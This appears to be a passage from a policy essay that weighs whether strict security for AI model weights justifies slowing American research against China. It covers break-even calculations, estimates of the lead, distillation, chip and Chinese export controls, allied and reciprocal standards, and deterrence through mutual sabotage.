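Stronger security reduces the chance of theft to 10% but slows American research by a fraction s. American developers then make 12 × (1 − s) months of progress while Chinese developers make 12, so the lead shrinks to 6 − 12s months if nobody steals it. The expected lead is

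0.9 × (6 − 12s)

The expected lead is more than 3 months as long as the slowdown, s, is below about 22%. With Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown, the expected lead is 4.3 months, so security is clearly worthwhile.

The result changes if theft is less likely under present security. If the chance is only 20%, the expected lead without stronger security is 4.8 months, and the limit on s falls to about 6%. A 10% slowdown would then shorten the lead by more than the stronger security saved. Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90% with 0% leaves out this possibility because he assumes China will steal everything without stronger security and nothing with it.

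More generally, let L be the lead and H the horizon, both in months, and let p and q be the chances of theft without and with stronger security. Security increases the expected lead if

s < (L / H) × (p − q) / (1 − q)

The table gives the largest acceptable slowdown over 12 months.

| Lead at the start | Theft falls from 50% to 10% | Theft falls from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7% | 2% |
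| 6 months | 22% | 6% |
| 9 months | 33% | 8% |
| 12 months | 44% | 11% |

SL5 is hard to fit within these limits. Even in the mildest of the earlier examples, research takes 1.4 times as long under SL5, a 29% loss of speed. That loss is too large for a 6-month lead, even when the chance of theft is 50%. A standard that reserved the strictest controls for a few dangerous models would slow less of the work and be more likely to stay within the limit.

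Reducing the chance of theft to 10% may also be beyond a private company. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme, if stealing them were its top priority. Reducing the chance to single digits would take something like a government project. If a company's own efforts reduced the chance only from 50% to 35%, the limit for a 6-month lead would be about 12%.

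#### What the calculation omits

A theft may erase only part of the lead. If it erased half, the limit would fall from 22% to about 11%. The limit also depends on the time horizon, because both the delay and a thief's opportunities accumulate. Over two years, with the same yearly chances of theft, the limit is about 17%.

The calculation treats every month of lead as equally valuable, which may be wrong. If developers need 4 months to make a powerful system safe, strong security that slows research by 22% never leaves enough time, because it reduces the lead to 3.3 months even if nobody steals anything. Without it, developers have a 50% chance of keeping all 6 months. But if they need only one month, strong security is much better, because it raises their chance of having that month from 50% to 90%.

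The calculation also leaves out every harm except the loss of the lead. A stolen model could end up with Russia, North Korea or a terrorist group, and an intruder who can copy a model may also be able to tamper with it. These harms justify some security even if America has no lead to protect. They are also a reason not to judge a standard only by its effect on the race with China.

### How far ahead American developers are

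The lead in the example is 6 months. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, estimated in June 2026 that the lead was six to nine months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports his estimate and also cites Stanford's AI Index, according to which Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality.

These two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the gap on Stanford's measure shrank by about 0.6 percentage points a month. At that pace it would have closed by about May 2025, yet a year later Sacks still saw a lead of at least six months. When both models score close to full marks, the gap between their scores is a poor measure of how many months apart they are, just as two students six months apart in a course may both score 98% on an easy exam.

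The lead also varies by ability. Axios reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, drew praise for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work. But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart rated recent Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. For a security standard, the lead in cyberattacks and AI research matters more than the average lead across many tests.

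All these estimates rely on models that outsiders can use. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may have much better models in private. American developers also have unreleased models, so a thief who took one could gain more than the gap between public models suggests.

The gap is much larger when measured by computing power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If training compute were all that mattered, China would be more than three years behind. Its companies have evidently made up most of the difference with better methods, whether their own or taken from others.

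### What China could do with a stolen model

A shortage of chips limits how much China could gain from stealing a model. With about a sixteenth of America's computing power, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

Chinese companies can partly get around the shortage by renting chips abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to limit this. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters will need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

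A limit of that size does much more to prevent training than to prevent espionage. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But their combined 60 terabytes of memory could hold 30 copies of a 2-terabyte model, or somewhat fewer because the model's working data also needs memory. An intelligence service could do a lot of hacking with 20 copies. Chip controls therefore make stolen weights less useful for catching up in AI, but they don't make it safe to lose the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks.

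Aschenbrenner thinks China's shortage may not last, because China could build power stations and data centres faster than America. If he is right, a theft would do more damage in a few years than today. For most models in 2026, a theft would probably erase only part of the lead, so less delay is acceptable than the table suggests.

### How much distillation explains

A security standard for model weights would do little to stop distillation, the form of copying that the US government complained about most in 2026. In an April memo quoted in TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier AI systems". In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation against six companies.

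The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026 of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 29 billion, or about 0.2% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it could help a lot in post-training, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools.

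Before the agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' AI development, Abiri gave other reasons for China's progress. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. Companies published many of their models, and 47% of top AI researchers had been undergraduates at Chinese universities. The chip shortage also pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

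Distillation probably explains part of how Chinese companies catch up on skills that American models already have. It can't easily explain advances that American companies haven't made, or the skill it takes to train a large model. The restrictions that American developers have begun to impose may provide better evidence. OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. If such restrictions work and distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year or two. If they keep pace, Chinese companies' own research is probably more important than the agencies suggest.

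Distillation can lower or raise the break-even slowdown. If it would reduce America's lead to 3 months even without a theft, security has less of a lead to protect, and the break-even slowdown falls from 22% to about 11%. But Chinese companies that learn from American models also slow down when those models improve more slowly, so the more China depends on copying, the less of its lead America loses by slowing down. If every 10% slowdown in America slowed China by 5%, the break-even slowdown for a 6-month lead would double to 44%.

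The other large gap in a rule for weights is that it doesn't protect algorithmic insights. Aschenbrenner thinks these could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times the computing power, and that their loss is the most likely way for China to stay competitive. His example of what secrecy can achieve is Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of graphite. German physicists then measured it wrongly, concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb project. Even if the error mattered as much as he says, Fermi's silence helped only because the Germans made a mistake that nobody corrected. Chinese AI researchers can test ideas quickly and have many published results to check them against.

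Aschenbrenner also expected in 2024 that American companies would pull far ahead of China and of open models unless their secrets leaked. The companies haven't pulled far ahead. That could be because the secrets leaked, as he feared, or because others found the same methods independently. In the second case, stricter secrecy would have preserved less of the lead than he hoped.

### China starts protecting its own models

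Until recently, Chinese companies gave away the weights of most of their best models. Webster, who writes on Chinese technology policy, says the government has allowed this because open models spread Chinese technology around the world and attract investors and talent to start-ups. They also help companies that lack the chips to serve every customer, because users can run the models on their own machines. In August 2026 he thought Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance these benefits against security, and that the models' growing hacking ability might change its mind about allowing open releases.

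On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need a licence to export the weights, key checkpoints, source code or training techniques of a large model that passes any of three thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was known to have reached the compute threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

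China's draft export controls would ban some exports outright. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), these include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". Companies must already register exports of all the listed technologies, but the restrictions were still a proposal in early December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them.

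China's draft export rule wouldn't end the open release of AI models. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

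Some companies have become more cautious anyway. The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote in November that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

None of this is a security standard. An export rule stops a company from selling or giving away its weights, but it doesn't stop a spy from stealing them. These accounts of the draft mention no level of protection that a Chinese developer must reach. The measures do weaken the argument that rules bind only American companies. If they slowed Chinese progress by 5%, the limit in the example would rise from 22% to about 24%. They could also make American weights more tempting to steal if they left fewer equally good models free to download.

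### An American, allied or reciprocal standard

An American standard is the quickest to adopt and would cover most of the developers whose weights China would most want. But those companies also keep weights and staff abroad, and a thief can choose the weakest site. If each of three sites independently had a 10% chance of theft, the chance of theft from at least one would be about 27%. A developer that expands into allied countries therefore needs to protect its weights at least as well there as at home.

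The Atlantic Council cites the spyware industry as a warning. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to restrict spyware exports, but some never joined and others enforced the agreement loosely. Companies set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. The think tank sees the same pattern in AI, where OpenAI and Google have reportedly sold services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American law allows this even though the parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties.

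This is a strong argument for allied rules on who can buy access, since a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary cheaply. It is a weaker argument for allied rules on protecting weights, because a frontier developer can't move its data centres as easily as a spyware company moves its office, and it depends on chips whose export the United States controls. The November rule already requires data centres abroad to check who owns their customers, and requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The American government could also use these controls to require any site holding an American developer's weights to meet the American standard.

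Allies would accept such conditions more readily in return for reliable access to American models, which an allied standard could promise to countries that meet it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The department later lifted the restrictions, but an ally that had just lost access would have had little reason to spend money guarding American models.

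A reciprocal standard would bind China as well. America shouldn't make its own protection conditional on China's agreement, because China could then keep American weights vulnerable by refusing. Limits on weapons often make sense only if both sides accept them, but better security would protect American weights even if China didn't secure its own.

The United States and China do share an interest in keeping weights away from terrorists and criminals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares this to securing nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's enriched uranium to keep it from reaching anyone else. A reciprocal standard could start with something like SL3, which is meant to protect against criminals and ordinary insiders. Each country could also agree to warn the other if someone stole a dangerous model.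 In October 2026, the two governments were already discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents.

### Whether stronger security calms the race

Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think that if a state gets close to building an overwhelmingly powerful AI, its frightened rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals might corrupt the training data, disrupt the cooling or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none will dare to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

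On this theory, very strong defences are dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of a fortified data centre could make a rival fear a bid for dominance. They also think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible. A serious attempt could take years and drive away many researchers, since a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead protect weights against well-resourced terrorists and against insiders who want to publish them for ideological reasons.

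Their argument is strongest against hiding a project completely. A rival that can't see what is happening inside may assume the worst, and if its hackers can no longer quietly disrupt a training run, its remaining options are more violent. But a rival that can't steal a model's weights could still cut off power to the data centre, so a developer can guard against theft without ending the mutual threat on which the theory relies.

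Hendrycks and colleagues also skip the middle of RAND's scale. SL4 is meant to stop the routine operations of capable states, which fall between terrorist attacks and a superpower's best effort. It would make theft harder without trying to stop everything a superpower could do. It would still need stricter checks on staff, but these could focus on the few people who handle weights, so a company wouldn't have to exclude every researcher of a particular nationality.

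Weak security can also make a race worse. A leader that expects China to steal its next model has little reason to pause for safety tests, because the theft could end its lead during the pause. Securing the weights makes a pause less risky, but a rival that can no longer steal them might spend more on its own research or take more risks to catch up. Nobody has good evidence on which reaction would be stronger.

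Secure weights could also make an international agreement easier to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a country can't monitor how another country uses a model if copies may be running elsewhere. If strong security keeps the weights in one data centre, inspectors need to watch only that one. The paper lists protection against theft among the measures that governments must start early. Thiergart also leads an effort to promote SL5, but the argument doesn't depend on SL5 specifically.

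They add that an agreement might not be necessary at first. If export controls and very strong security preserved America's lead, the US government could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law. This would work only until another country could build a comparable model, which may not take long given a lead of six to nine months.

Inspections and security can conflict, because a secure building would normally exclude an inspector from a rival country. One answer is to inspect the hardware instead of the software. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips, such as 128 at a time, with fast connections within each group but very slow connections to everything else. The chips could run models for users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run, and an inspector could confirm this by examining the hardware. The SL5 draft uses a similar limit to stop thieves from copying weights.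 American developers could therefore install such limits for their own protection, and the government could decide later whether to let Chinese inspectors see them.
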